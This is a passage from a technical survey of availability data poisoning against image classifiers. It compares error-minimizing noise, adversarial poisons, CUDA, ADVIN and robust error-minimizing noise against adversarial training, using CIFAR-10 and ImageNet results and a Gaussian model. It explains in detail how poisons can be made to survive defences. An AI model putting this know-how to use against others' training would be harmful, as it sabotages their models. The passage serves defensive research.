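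In the model, the second poison is almost harmless to a standard victim. With σ = 1, no choice of η or number of weak features brings that victim's accuracy below 82.7%, yet error-minimizing noise can push real networks close to chance. The model's classifier weighs all features optimally, whereas Tao and colleagues point to evidence that networks trained by gradient descent rely mostly on a few easy features and make little use of others that also predict the label. The model therefore helps to explain how adversarial training removes error-minimizing noise, but not why the noise is so damaging.

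The other failure occurs with an ℓ2 budget. Adversarial training then doesn't change the direction of the best linear classifier, so the victim of the first poison would stay at 15.9%. The theorem still applies but doesn't help, because the poison's ℓ2 length is about 3.5 and the poisoned class means are only 2 from the best decision boundary. Even the most robust linear classifier therefore has an adversarial risk above 90%. On real images, however, Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget works well.

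### Six attacks and a control

Tao and colleagues tested the defence on *Learning to Confuse* and five attacks that need less compute. Two compute a separate perturbation for each image, one toward a fixed wrong class and the other toward the true class. Two others do the same but use a single pattern for all images of a class. The last adds a random pattern to each class and needs no surrogate. Poisoner and victim both used a radius of 8/255, and the victim was a ResNet-18.

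As a control, they trained victims on images with fresh random noise from within the same radius. This exposes the victim to many points near each image without searching for the ones it gets wrong.

| CIFAR-10 training set | Standard training | Random-noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| *Learning to Confuse* | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
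| Each image toward a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Each image toward its true class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, toward a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, toward the true class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

With adversarial training, every victim's accuracy is either above the clean result or at most 2.4 percentage points below it. Random noise helps noticeably only against the random patterns, where it recovers 17 percentage points. Fowl and colleagues found the same contrast with their class-targeted poison. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 83.01% with adversarial training and 6.55% with random noise. Random noise almost never points from the poisoned image toward the clean one, so the victim can keep using the poisoner's pattern.

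In the Gaussian model, a poison that strengthens the correct features raises the accuracy of an adversarially trained victim. Similarly, adversarial training on images perturbed toward their true class gave 86.74% accuracy, compared with 85.18% for training on clean data. Tao and colleagues also tried two variants of adversarial training, and these perturbed images gave higher accuracy than clean data with both (88.98% against 87.43%, and 82.68% against 81.90%). Images perturbed toward a wrong class gave slightly lower accuracy than clean data under all three methods. The differences are small and come from single runs, but their direction matches the Gaussian model's predictions.

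The defence also worked on other victim architectures and on a two-class subset of ImageNet. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports a similar pattern for a partly different set of attacks. Adversarial training brought accuracy to about the same level for all of them.

### How large the victim's radius must be

Victims often recover at radii well below the poison radius. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, trained ResNet-18 victims at several radii on three poisons with ε_p = 8/255. These were error-minimizing noise, the class-targeted adversarial poison of Fowl and colleagues, and the neural tangent generalization attack, which approximates the victim's training with a kernel method. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

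| Victim radius ε_v | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poison | Neural tangent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 16.27% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 41.53% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 85.13% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 89.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 88.96% |

At 4/255, half the poison radius, all three victims are within 1.5 points of the clean result. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because at that radius the clean images can lie outside the region the victim searches. The victim recovers because it no longer uses the poisoner's features, as in the Gaussian model.

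When the victim is adversarially trained at 1/255, the adversarial poison loses nearly all its effect, while error-minimizing noise is still strong. On clean data, the same training lowers the victim's accuracy by less than one point, so the victim loses few useful features. Those it does lose apparently include the ones the adversarial poison depends on.

An adversarial poison has to use part of its budget to overcome the patterns that identify the image's true class before it can add patterns of another class, so the false signal that remains is weak. Error-minimizing noise uses its budget to strengthen whatever already predicts the label. In the Gaussian model, a weak feature ends up with a mean of size ε_p − η under the adversarial poison and ε_p + η under error-minimizing noise, and the victim stops using the feature once ε_v reaches that size. The model gives the right order in which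 the poisons fail on CIFAR-10 but not the right radii, since both fail far below 8/255. One likely reason is that real perturbations vary from image to image, so the pattern shared by a whole class is weaker than the perturbation of any single image.

The adversarial poison in this comparison was also weaker than the original. It left the standard victim with 22.51% accuracy, whereas Fowl and colleagues had reported single-digit accuracies, so a stronger version might withstand slightly more adversarial training.

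On other datasets the order changes. With ε_v = 1/255, Fu and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Dataset | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poison | Neural tangent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.90% | 71.47% | 70.03% | 65.74% |
| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 76.20% | 74.88% | 75.14% | 63.28% |

Error-minimizing noise is as fragile here as the adversarial poison, and the neural tangent attack lasts longest. Lowering the surrogate's loss can therefore produce features that survive the victim's adversarial training at a small radius, as on CIFAR-10, but not reliably. The datasets differ in both the number of classes and the number of images per class, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the two.

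The simplicity of the perturbations doesn't explain the difference either. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone, each labeled with the label of the image it came from. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimizing noise, the neural tangent attack and class-targeted adversarial poisons, and 91.5% on untargeted ones, compared with 49.9% on clean images. All these poisons therefore contain a pattern simple enough for a linear model to learn. However, Yu and colleagues first scaled every perturbation to the same length, so their test doesn't show how large a victim radius each pattern would withstand.

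Fu and colleagues also tracked the victim's loss during training. Error-minimizing noise is meant to make the loss so small that the model has nothing left to learn. The inner search in adversarial training raises the loss again, and as ε_v grows, the loss curve on poisoned data eventually matches the curve on clean data.

Tao and colleagues varied the victim radius in the ℓ2 norm, with a poison radius of 0.5. Accuracy was highest at a victim radius of about 0.25 for perturbations computed image by image and about 0.4 for computed patterns shared by a whole class, and it fell slightly at larger radii. The larger value for shared patterns fits the idea that they give the victim a stronger signal. But a radius of only 0.1 removed much of the effect of random class patterns. Two such patterns are about 0.7 apart, so a perturbation of 0.1 can't turn one into the other, and the victim could have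 kept using them but mostly did not. A poison that is very easy to learn under standard training therefore isn't necessarily hard to remove.

### Poisons that lie outside the victim's ball

The theorem requires the clean image to be within the victim's radius of the poisoned one. One artificial dataset has a misleading feature that is too large to remove within such a radius. Each image has a handwritten zero or one in its top half and a CIFAR-10 car or truck in its bottom half. In training, the digit always matches the vehicle, and a standard model learns to use only the digit. When the digits are random at test time, its accuracy drops to about 49%.

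Earlier researchers tried adversarial training on this dataset with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, but reached only 49–52% accuracy with random digits. Changing each pixel by at most 0.3, where black is 0 and white is 1, can't turn a digit zero into a one. Tao and colleagues instead let the adversary change the digit half without limit but not the vehicle half. Three architectures then reached 89–91% with random digits. Adversarial training can remove even a large, visible shortcut if the victim knows where it is.

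Published claims conflict about poisons that aren't confined to a small ℓ∞ radius. In *Towards Generalizable Data Protection With Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe two of them as vulnerable to adversarial training. These are CUDA, which blurs the images of each class with a different filter, and LSP, the synthetic, linearly separable noise of Yu and colleagues. Fang and colleagues argue that both methods work directly on pixels and ignore the features of the data, but their own comparison across victim radii includes neither method.

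Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, did run the experiment for their method. For CIFAR-10, they draw one random 3 × 3 filter per class, with one entry equal to 1 and the others between 0 and 0.3, apply it to every image of that class, and rescale the result. A ResNet-18 with standard training on these images reaches 18.48% accuracy on clean test images. When all classes share one filter, accuracy is 90.47%, so the blur does little harm. The victim trained with per-class filters has learned to recognize them. It classifies 99.91% of test images correctly when they carry their own class's filter, but only 2.53% when the filters are permuted among the classes.

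Adversarial training at 4/255 raises the accuracy on clean images to 44.40%. Clean training data give 89.51% at this radius, and the three poisons that Fu and colleagues tested all allow at least 88%. The gap between CUDA and clean data is also large on other datasets and architectures:

| Dataset and victim, ε_v = 4/255 | Clean data | CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.51% | 44.40% |
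| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 87.51% | 42.98% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 91.21% | 53.02% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 83.27% | 45.95% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 64.50% | 34.34% |
| ImageNet, first 100 classes, ResNet-18 | 66.62% | 38.68% |

Training the CIFAR-10 victim at a larger radius lowers its accuracy further, to 32.85% at 8/255 and 19.32% at 16/255. The poison may not be responsible for the whole decline, since adversarial training at 16/255 would also reduce accuracy substantially on clean data, and Sadasivan and colleagues give no clean-data results at either radius. At 8/255 the poison clearly causes most of the loss, because Tao and colleagues reached 85.18% on clean data at that radius. So the claim of Fang and colleagues is wrong for CUDA, where adversarial training helps but leaves most of the loss in place.

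CUDA survives because blurring changes some pixels far more than these victims allow for. For example, a filter might have 1 at its centre and 0.15, the average value, everywhere else. In an image with a plain white area, a white pixel beside a straight black edge then falls from 1 to about 0.80 after rescaling, a change of 52/255. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that the size of CUDA's perturbation can't be controlled directly, which also makes it hard to compare CUDA fairly with bounded poisons. A filter also changes how neighbouring pixels vary together. In a two-class Gaussian model, the two filters give the classes different covariances as well as different means, and the victim can use both to tell the classes apart.

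Sadasivan and colleagues also tried to adapt the defence to the poison by having the inner adversary choose a filter for each class instead of a perturbation for each image. This gave 38–46% accuracy, depending on the filter size. The proof of Theorem 1 would also apply to this adversary if one of its filters could turn the blurred image back into the clean one. But undoing a 3 × 3 blur exactly generally takes a filter much larger than the 7 × 7 maximum they allowed, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

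No comparable test shows whether adversarial training removes LSP. Yu and colleagues draw random points clustered by class, enlarge each coordinate into an 8 × 8 patch, and add the resulting pattern to an image. This lowers a standard ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.54%, but they report no results for adversarial training. They limit the noise's ℓ2 norm to the equivalent of a root-mean-square change of 6/255 per pixel. Individual pixels may change by more than 8/255, but adversarial training at that radius would cover most of the noise.

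The tested poison most similar to LSP is the random class pattern of Tao and colleagues, which is also linearly separable, needs no surrogate and has a root-mean-square change of about 4.6/255. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of a model trained on it from 10.12% to 84.57%. LSP would therefore probably fail against adversarial training at 8/255, though its coarse patches might make it more durable than fine random noise. Fang and colleagues also say it would fail, but they are mistaken in attributing this to LSP ignoring the data's features, because CUDA ignores them just as much and still works against adversarial training.

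### Low adversarial risk and generalization

Even when the clean image is inside the ball, the bound helps only if the victim's adversarial risk is low. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network's robust accuracy is usually far below its natural accuracy, so the bound guarantees much lower accuracy than the 83–87% that Tao and colleagues measured. In practice, most of the recovery comes from a change in which features the victim uses.

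The victim also can't compute its adversarial risk exactly, because PGD can miss a clean image on which the victim fails. Tao and colleagues suggest closing this gap with certified training, which uses a provable upper limit on the loss within the radius.

Low adversarial risk on the poisoned training set guarantees low error only on the clean originals of those images. The victim must still generalize from them to new images, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence depends on this generalization. A poisoner who knows that the victim trains adversarially could still attack, for example by making the features of different classes overlap so much that no classifier can achieve low adversarial risk.

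Finally, the theorem covers only natural accuracy. A victim that cares only about natural accuracy would rather not train adversarially, since doing so lowers it by about nine points on clean CIFAR-10. A victim that trains adversarially because it needs robustness has no such guarantee for its robust accuracy, which a poisoner can target instead.

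## Poisons made on an adversarially trained surrogate

An adversarially trained victim relies little on non-robust features, so a poisoner who expects such a victim might choose a surrogate that also relies little on them. The poison would then have to change robust features, which the victim uses.

Research on test-time attacks, which use a surrogate to perturb images so that they fool an already trained target, gives some support for making poisons on an adversarially trained surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), perturbations of up to 16/255 from standard surrogates left adversarially trained targets with 48.09% accuracy. Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates left standard targets with 26.58% accuracy and adversarially trained targets with even less. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), plain PGD on a robust Swin-B, a transformer-based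 image classifier, fooled four targets 78.5% of the time on average with the same perturbation limit.

Making the surrogate more robust may not help further. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by robust accuracy and picked one surrogate at random from each tenth of the ranking. It found no correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred, with coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5. But with only ten surrogates, a coefficient must exceed about 0.63 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The test also compared defended models only with one another.

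Two experiments from 2021 seem to contradict each other. In one, robust surrogates produced very weak poisons, while in the other they produced better poisons than standard surrogates did.

### Robust surrogates against standard victims

Fowl and colleagues made poisons on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and tested them on five victims with standard training. The table compares the victims' clean test accuracy under these poisons with their accuracy under poisons made on a standard ResNet-18. It also includes poisons made on a standard surrogate with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a much cruder attack that takes a single gradient step.

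| Victim | Clean data | Standard surrogate, PGD | Standard surrogate, FGSM | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.24% | 10.98% | 65.32% | 85.58% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 6.25% | 76.35% | 81.79% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.68% | 7.03% | 47.50% | 80.99% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90% | 7.16% | 59.44% | 80.39% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.31% | 6.11% | 74.77% | 77.70% |

The robust surrogate's poisons do less damage than FGSM on every architecture. They still do more than random noise of the same size, which leaves a ResNet-18 victim at 90.52% accuracy. Changing the surrogate's architecture matters far less than making it robust, since no victim exceeded 24% accuracy with any of five standard surrogates.

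Fowl and colleagues explain the failure by the features that robust models use, which are harder to perturb. Ilyas and colleagues had already found support for this explanation when they repeated their fixed-target relabelling experiment with a robust surrogate. They scored each new model both on the true labels of clean test images and on labels shifted by one class:

| Surrogate | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
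|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The model trained on the robust surrogate's images learned little from the perturbations. If the labels were shifted back, as in Nakkiran's argument, a victim trained on these images would have 65.5% clean accuracy, compared with 16.2% for one trained on the standard surrogate's images.

With random targets instead of a fixed shift, a model trained on the robust surrogate's images reached 25.2% on the true labels, compared with 63.3% for the standard surrogate. Guessing would give 10%, so the robust surrogate's perturbations carry some information about the target class. They probably move robust features slightly toward that class, which is the leakage Goh measured for standard surrogates.

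Tao and colleagues (2022) instead say that Fowl and colleagues failed with a robust surrogate mainly because they raised its loss rather than lowering it. Tao and colleagues' own results make this unlikely for victims with standard training. When they lowered the loss on a slightly robust surrogate, such a victim kept 75.92% accuracy, compared with 8.60% under the ordinary adversarial poison from a standard surrogate.

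A slightly robust surrogate can still help with test-time attacks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that surrogates adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of only 0.01 produce targeted adversarial examples that transfer much better than those from standard surrogates.

### Why robust features cost more to change

Attacks on a robust surrogate often fail to change the surrogate's own prediction. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues classifies 90.83% of clean test images correctly, and 70.90% when an attacker can change each image by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, the radius they also used for their relabelled datasets. The attacks therefore turn a correct prediction into a wrong one on only about a fifth of the images. Changing the prediction to a particular wrong class is harder still.

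In the Gaussian model, a surrogate with ε_s of at least 0.05 uses only the strong feature. The gradient for the 1,200 weak features is then zero, so PGD doesn't change them. Poisoning with ε_p = 0.1 lowers the strong feature's mean from 1 to 0.9. A standard victim trained on these data has 97.7% clean accuracy, the same as without the poison. The poisoner would need a radius above 1 to reverse the strong feature, which is twenty times the radius needed to reverse a weak one.

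A robust victim cannot fall back on the weak features, but it raises the cost of reversing the others. Suppose a feature has mean m on clean data and the victim trains at ε_v. By the shrinkage rule the victim uses the feature only if m > ε_v. A poison that moves the feature by ε_p against the label changes its mean to m − ε_p, and the outcome depends on the poison radius:

- If ε_p < m − ε_v, the victim still uses the feature correctly, with a smaller weight.
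- If ε_p lies between m − ε_v and m + ε_v, the victim ignores the feature.
- If ε_p > m + ε_v, the victim uses the feature the wrong way round.

Since m is greater than ε_v, reversing a feature that the victim would have used requires ε_p > 2ε_v. When both radii are 8/255, the poisoner can make the victim ignore some robust features but cannot reverse any. If ε_p rises to 32/255, the poisoner can reverse features with means between 8/255 and 24/255. A standard victim is easier to mislead, because ε_p only has to exceed m.

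These thresholds come from a linear model in which every image of a class receives the same perturbation, so they are only a rough guide to neural networks. But they suggest that a poisoner with a robust surrogate needs a much larger perturbation radius than the usual 8/255.

### Larger poisons against robust victims

In 2021, Zhirui Wang, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang developed ADVIN, an attack meant to survive the victim's adversarial training. In a preliminary test with a poison radius of ε_p = 32/255, adversarial poisons made on an adversarially trained surrogate lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained victim from about 50% to about 30%. Poisons from a standard surrogate had almost no effect.

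The test differs from that of Fowl and colleagues in several ways at once:

| | Fowl and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's training | Standard | Adversarial |
| Poison radius | 8/255 | 32/255 |
| Target labels | Apparently any wrong class | One fixed wrong class for each class |
| Measure of damage | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| Better surrogate | Standard | Robust |

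In both tests, the better surrogate is the one trained like the victim, so it uses features similar to the victim's. The victim's training can therefore explain why the better surrogate differs between the tests.

Matching the surrogate to the victim isn't enough when the poison radius is small, though. Tao and colleagues made adversarial poisons at 8/255 on a surrogate trained at 2/255 and tested them on victims trained at 8/255. The poisons lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2 to 3 percentage points across five architectures. The match was imperfect because the surrogate was less robust than the victims. Still, the result agrees with the Gaussian model, in which the poisoner cannot reverse a robust victim's features when the poison radius equals the victim's training radius.

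The choice of metric also affects how strong the poison looks. The results for the finished ADVIN attack show that robust accuracy can fall a long way while the victim still classifies most unperturbed images correctly. Robust accuracy would not have been a useful metric for Fowl and colleagues, because victims with standard training have almost none even when their training data is clean.

### One wrong class for each class

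ADVIN pushes all images of one class toward the same wrong class. When Wang and colleagues instead chose each image's target at random, or used the class to which the surrogate assigned the lowest probability, the poisons failed against robust victims.

The threshold for reversing a feature suggests why consistency matters so much here. If the poison moves a feature in only a share s of a class's images, the class mean moves by about sε_p, and the victim learns the reversed feature only if sε_p > m + ε_v. For ε_p = 32/255 and ε_v = 8/255, even the most easily reversed feature that the victim uses requires s above one half. With ten classes and random targets, the poison pushes only about one image in nine toward any particular wrong class. A standard victim needs only sε_p > m, so a small share may be enough for a weak feature.

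The least likely class is a more regular choice than a random one. But several classes can share the same least likely class, in which case its features don't identify any one label. Fowl and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their untargeted attack on ImageNet, which pushed images into a relatively small number of classes.

More recent work also connects a poison's strength to how alike the poisoned images of a class are. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and for their poisoned versions, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. Across ten poisons, those that reduced mutual information more also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They also proved that, if each class's poisoned features are roughly Gaussian, mutual information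 has an upper bound that falls as the features become less spread out within each class.

Their attack makes the features of poisoned images more similar within a class and less similar between classes. It lowers a standard ResNet-18 victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.95%, and Zhu and colleagues report that it also outperforms earlier poisons against adversarial training. Their theory doesn't include target labels, but fixed targets should have a similar effect because they move all images of a class toward the same region of the surrogate's feature space, while random targets would scatter them.

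### Training the surrogate on its own poisons

The full ADVIN attack adds a loop in which the poisoner computes perturbations on the surrogate, adversarially trains the surrogate on the poisoned images, and repeats. The surrogate is thus trained much as the victim will be. After the first round, the poisoner computes each perturbation on a model that has already learned from earlier versions of the poison, whereas a frozen surrogate has learned only from clean data. This probably favours patterns that keep their influence during adversarial training.

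On CIFAR-10 at ε_p = 32/255, ADVIN lowers a robust victim's natural accuracy from 85.14% to 56.52% and its robust accuracy from 51.71% to 0.57%. It also harms victims that use other architectures or other adversarial training algorithms. A victim with standard training has 13.1% natural accuracy, so a poison developed on a robust surrogate can also work against a standard victim if its radius is large enough.

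The failure doesn't show during the victim's training. Its robust accuracy on the poisoned training images is above 90%, far higher than the 51.71% that clean training gives on test images. The poisoner's patterns are too large for the victim's inner search to remove, whereas the corresponding patterns in clean images are much fainter. The victim still classifies more than half of clean images correctly, but a test-time attacker can make it misclassify nearly all of those.

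The radius of 32/255 lets the poisoner change each colour value by up to an eighth of its full range, four times the usual limit. Changes that large are much easier to see, which is a drawback for one of ADVIN's proposed uses, protecting people's selfies from unauthorized training.

The victim can also respond by training at a larger radius. ADVIN's effect collapses once ε_v reaches 16/255, although Tao and colleagues still list 16/255 among the radii at which the poison lowers performance. That is half the poison radius, where the condition ε_p > 2ε_v stops holding. This agreement is suggestive but doesn't show that ADVIN works by reversing robust features, because victims in Fu and colleagues' experiments also recovered at about half the poison radius, including from poisons made on standard surrogates.

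### Whether the poison must use robust features

Wang and colleagues argue that a poisoner must use robust features to defeat adversarial training. Their preliminary test supports this, since only the poisons made on the robust surrogate worked. But two of their other results count against it.

They also tested error-minimizing noise from a standard surrogate at 32/255, and it lowered the robust victim's robust accuracy to 13.34%. It did more damage than the robust surrogate's adversarial poisons did without the loop. The larger radius seems to explain the damage. In Tao and colleagues' test of error-minimizing noise at 8/255, the victim's robust accuracy was 50.74%, compared with 50.63% for clean training data.

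In an ablation called STDIN, Wang and colleagues kept ADVIN's loop but used standard training for the surrogate. STDIN still caused most of the damage that ADVIN did, so a robust surrogate strengthens the attack but isn't necessary for it.

The Gaussian model shows how non-robust features can be enough. In the table, ε_p = 0.4 and ε_v = 0.1, the same ratio as 32/255 to 8/255, and robustness is tested at radius 0.1.

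| Poison | Mean of strong feature | Mean of each weak feature | Victim's natural accuracy | Victim's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.05 | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| Adversarial, robust surrogate | 0.60 | 0.05 | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| Adversarial, standard surrogate | 0.60 | −0.35 | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Error-minimizing, standard surrogate | 1.40 | 0.45 | 96.6% | 5.2% |

Error-minimizing noise raises each weak feature's mean from 0.05 to 0.45. The victim subtracts 0.1 from that mean and gives the feature a weight of 0.35, whereas training on clean data would have given it no weight. The victim's natural accuracy is high because the weak features predict the label, but a test-time perturbation of 0.1 reverses all of them. On real images, the same kind of noise also left the victim with little robust accuracy.

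For adversarial poisons, the model predicts that the standard surrogate's poison will ruin the robust victim and that the robust surrogate's poison will do nothing. Wang and colleagues observed nearly the reverse. The robust surrogate's poison fails in the model because the only robust feature is far too strong to reverse. Real images presumably have many features of intermediate strength, some of which a perturbation within a radius of 32/255 can reverse.

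The standard surrogate's failure on real images is probably related to how consistent its perturbations are within a class. A standard network is so easy to fool that many different perturbations work, so even with a fixed target class, the part that a class's perturbations share may be too small to survive the victim's shrinkage. Error-minimizing noise, which is made by a surrogate that keeps learning from it, seems to have a stronger shared part.

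Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this account, since error-minimizing noise did far more damage than the adversarial poison when ε_p was again four times ε_v. STDIN also fits, because its loop trains a standard surrogate on its own poisons.

Robust features are necessary only in the sense that a pattern must survive perturbations of size ε_v in the poisoned training data for the victim to learn to rely on it. The pattern doesn't have to be robust in clean data, and the poisoner doesn't need a robust surrogate to find it. In the Gaussian model, a weak feature with a clean mean of 0.05 survives these perturbations once the poison raises its mean above 0.1.

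## Robust error-minimizing noise

ADVIN needed a poison radius of 32/255 to damage an adversarially trained victim. Fu and colleagues damage one at the usual 8/255 by modifying error-minimizing noise, which already seemed to give each class a stronger shared signal than adversarial poisons do.

### Error-minimizing noise and its weakness

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, compute error-minimizing noise on a surrogate that is itself still training:

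minimize over θ: E[ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_p of L(F(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Error-minimizing noise comes from the adversarial training objective with the inner maximization replaced by a minimization. The poisoner trains the surrogate for a few steps on the current noisy images, runs PGD with the sign reversed to update the noise on the whole dataset, and repeats until the surrogate's error rate falls below a threshold. Huang and colleagues limit the number of surrogate steps, presumably because a surrogate that had already learned the images would have a low loss without any noise.

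A ResNet-18 trained normally on the poisoned data reaches 19.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.77% when trained on clean data. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy falls from 96.02% to 8.22%. Huang and colleagues also tried noise that raises the loss, using 20 steps of PGD, but victim models still learned from the images. Fowl and colleagues later made that approach work with 250 steps.

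A victim model starts from random weights, so its loss on the poisoned images is high at first, and it must learn something to reduce that loss. Error-minimizing noise is easy to learn. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, even a linear classifier could fit the labels from the noise alone. The idea behind the noise, that a model learns nothing from an example with almost no loss, can't be the whole explanation, because the loss is low only for the surrogate.

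Adversarial training undoes the effect of error-minimizing noise by raising the loss again. The noise makes the loss low only at the poisoned image, and at nearby points the victim has to use the image's real content.

### Minimizing the loss after an attack

Fu and colleagues put the attack into the poisoner's objective. Their robust error-minimizing noise (REM) should keep the loss low even after an adversary has perturbed the image again:

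minimize over θ: Σᵢ min over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε_p of max over ‖δᵢᵃ‖∞ ≤ ε_s of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ + δᵢᵃ; θ), yᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the noise that the poisoner will release and δᵢᵃ is the adversary's perturbation, which the poisoner discards after each step.

The poisoner needs the gradient of the inner maximum to update δᵢ, but there is no formula for it. Fu and colleagues approximate it by running PGD to find a strong perturbation δᵢᵃ, holding it fixed, and differentiating the loss with respect to δᵢ. If the inner problem had a unique maximizer and PGD found it, this gradient would be exact by Danskin's theorem.

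Victims usually crop and flip their training images at random, and Fu and colleagues found that noise made with this objective failed when they did. They therefore average over random transformations t, replacing the inner problem with

min over δᵢ of E over t of [ max over δᵢᵃ of L(F(t(xᵢ + δᵢ) + δᵢᵃ; θ), yᵢ) ]

On CIFAR-10, the poisoner processes each batch of images as follows:

1. Draw five random transformations of the noisy images and attack each version with ten steps of PGD.
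2. Average the five resulting gradients, move the noise one step in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip it to ε_p. Do steps 1 and 2 ten times.
3. Draw one more transformation, attack the images again, and update the surrogate on the attacked images.

After 5,000 batches, the poisoner freezes the surrogate and uses it to compute the final noise for every image. Each batch takes about 560 gradient computations, compared with 11 for ordinary error-minimizing noise with the same number of noise steps. Fu and colleagues report running times that differ by a similar factor, 22.6 hours for the robust noise and 0.4 hours for the ordinary noise.

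### Why the poison radius must exceed the surrogate radius

Suppose that ε_p ≤ ε_s. Whatever noise δ the poisoner chooses, the adversary is allowed to choose δᵃ = −δ, which restores the clean image. The maximum over δᵃ is at least as large as the loss at that point, and since this holds for every δ, it holds for the best one:

min over δ of max over δᵃ of L(F(x + δ + δᵃ; θ), y) ≥ L(F(x; θ), y)

No noise can then push the surrogate's adversarial loss below its ordinary loss on the clean image. Random crops and flips don't change this, because they move the noise with the image but don't make the noise larger.

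Theorem 1 of *Better Safe Than Sorry* applies the same argument to the victim's radius, so the poisoner wants the poison radius ε_p to be larger than both the surrogate's radius ε_s and the victim's radius ε_v. The inequality doesn't determine how much larger, but Fu and colleagues found that results were most consistent across victims when ε_s was half of ε_p.

The Gaussian model can illustrate the condition. If we add 10,000 coordinates with no natural signal (mean 0 in both classes, σ = 1) and the surrogate starts with a tiny positive weight on each, error-minimizing noise moves every one of these coordinates by the full ε_p toward the label. When the surrogate retrains on the noisy data, the shrinkage rule gives each coordinate a weight of ε_p − ε_s if ε_p > ε_s, and the next round of noise strengthens the pattern. If ε_s ≥ ε_p, the weight becomes zero and the pattern disappears.

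The victim follows the same rule with its own radius. The table shows its clean accuracy when ε_p = 0.1 and the poison changes only the empty coordinates:

| Victim radius ε_v | Weight on each empty coordinate | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 0.10 | 65.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 63.4% | 97.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 57.4% | 84.1% |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 66.2% | 84.1% |
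| 0.10 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

On clean data, the empty coordinates only add random variation to the victim's score. Unlike reversed features, they can't push its accuracy below chance (50%), only toward it.

This is an illustration, not a model of how networks respond to REM. In it, the poison works almost up to ε_v = ε_p, and the noise is the same for every ε_s below ε_p. Neither is true in experiments, probably because real noise varies between images. Consistency matters, as it does for ADVIN's target classes. A pattern added to only a share s of a class's images survives only if sε_p > ε_v, so with ε_p = 8/255 and ε_v = 4/255, more than half of the images must share it.

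### Results at matched and mismatched radii

Fu and colleagues made REM with five surrogate radii and trained ResNet-18 victims on each version. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ε_p = 8/255.

| Victim radius ε_v | Clean data | ε_s = 0 | ε_s = 1/255 | ε_s = 2/255 | ε_s = 3/255 | ε_s = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 94.66% | 15.18% | 13.05% | 20.60% | 20.67% | 27.09% |
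| 1/255 | 93.74% | 27.20% | 14.28% | 22.60% | 25.11% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 75.42% | 29.78% | 25.41% | 27.29% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 88.08% | 73.08% | 46.18% | 30.85% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 89.15% | 86.34% | 75.14% | 47.51% | 48.16% |

Noise made with a surrogate radius of ε_s = 4/255 limits a victim trained at 4/255 to 48.16% accuracy, while the ordinary poisons that Fu and colleagues tested left it above 88%. Noise made at a small ε_s fails once the victim's radius is about 2/255 larger. Too large a surrogate radius weakens the attack much less, because the noise made at 4/255 still limits a victim with standard training to 27.09%. A poisoner who doesn't know how the victim will train should therefore prefer the larger surrogate radius.

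Against the most robust CIFAR-10 victim, ε_s = 3/255 does as well as 4/255, so the matching is less exact than the pattern suggests. The match matters more on CIFAR-100, where a victim trained at 4/255 reaches 41.43% accuracy with ε_s = 3/255 and 27.10% with ε_s = 4/255, compared with 64.50% on clean data. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, the two surrogate radii again perform alike, at 41.52% and 41.66%, compared with 66.62% on clean data.

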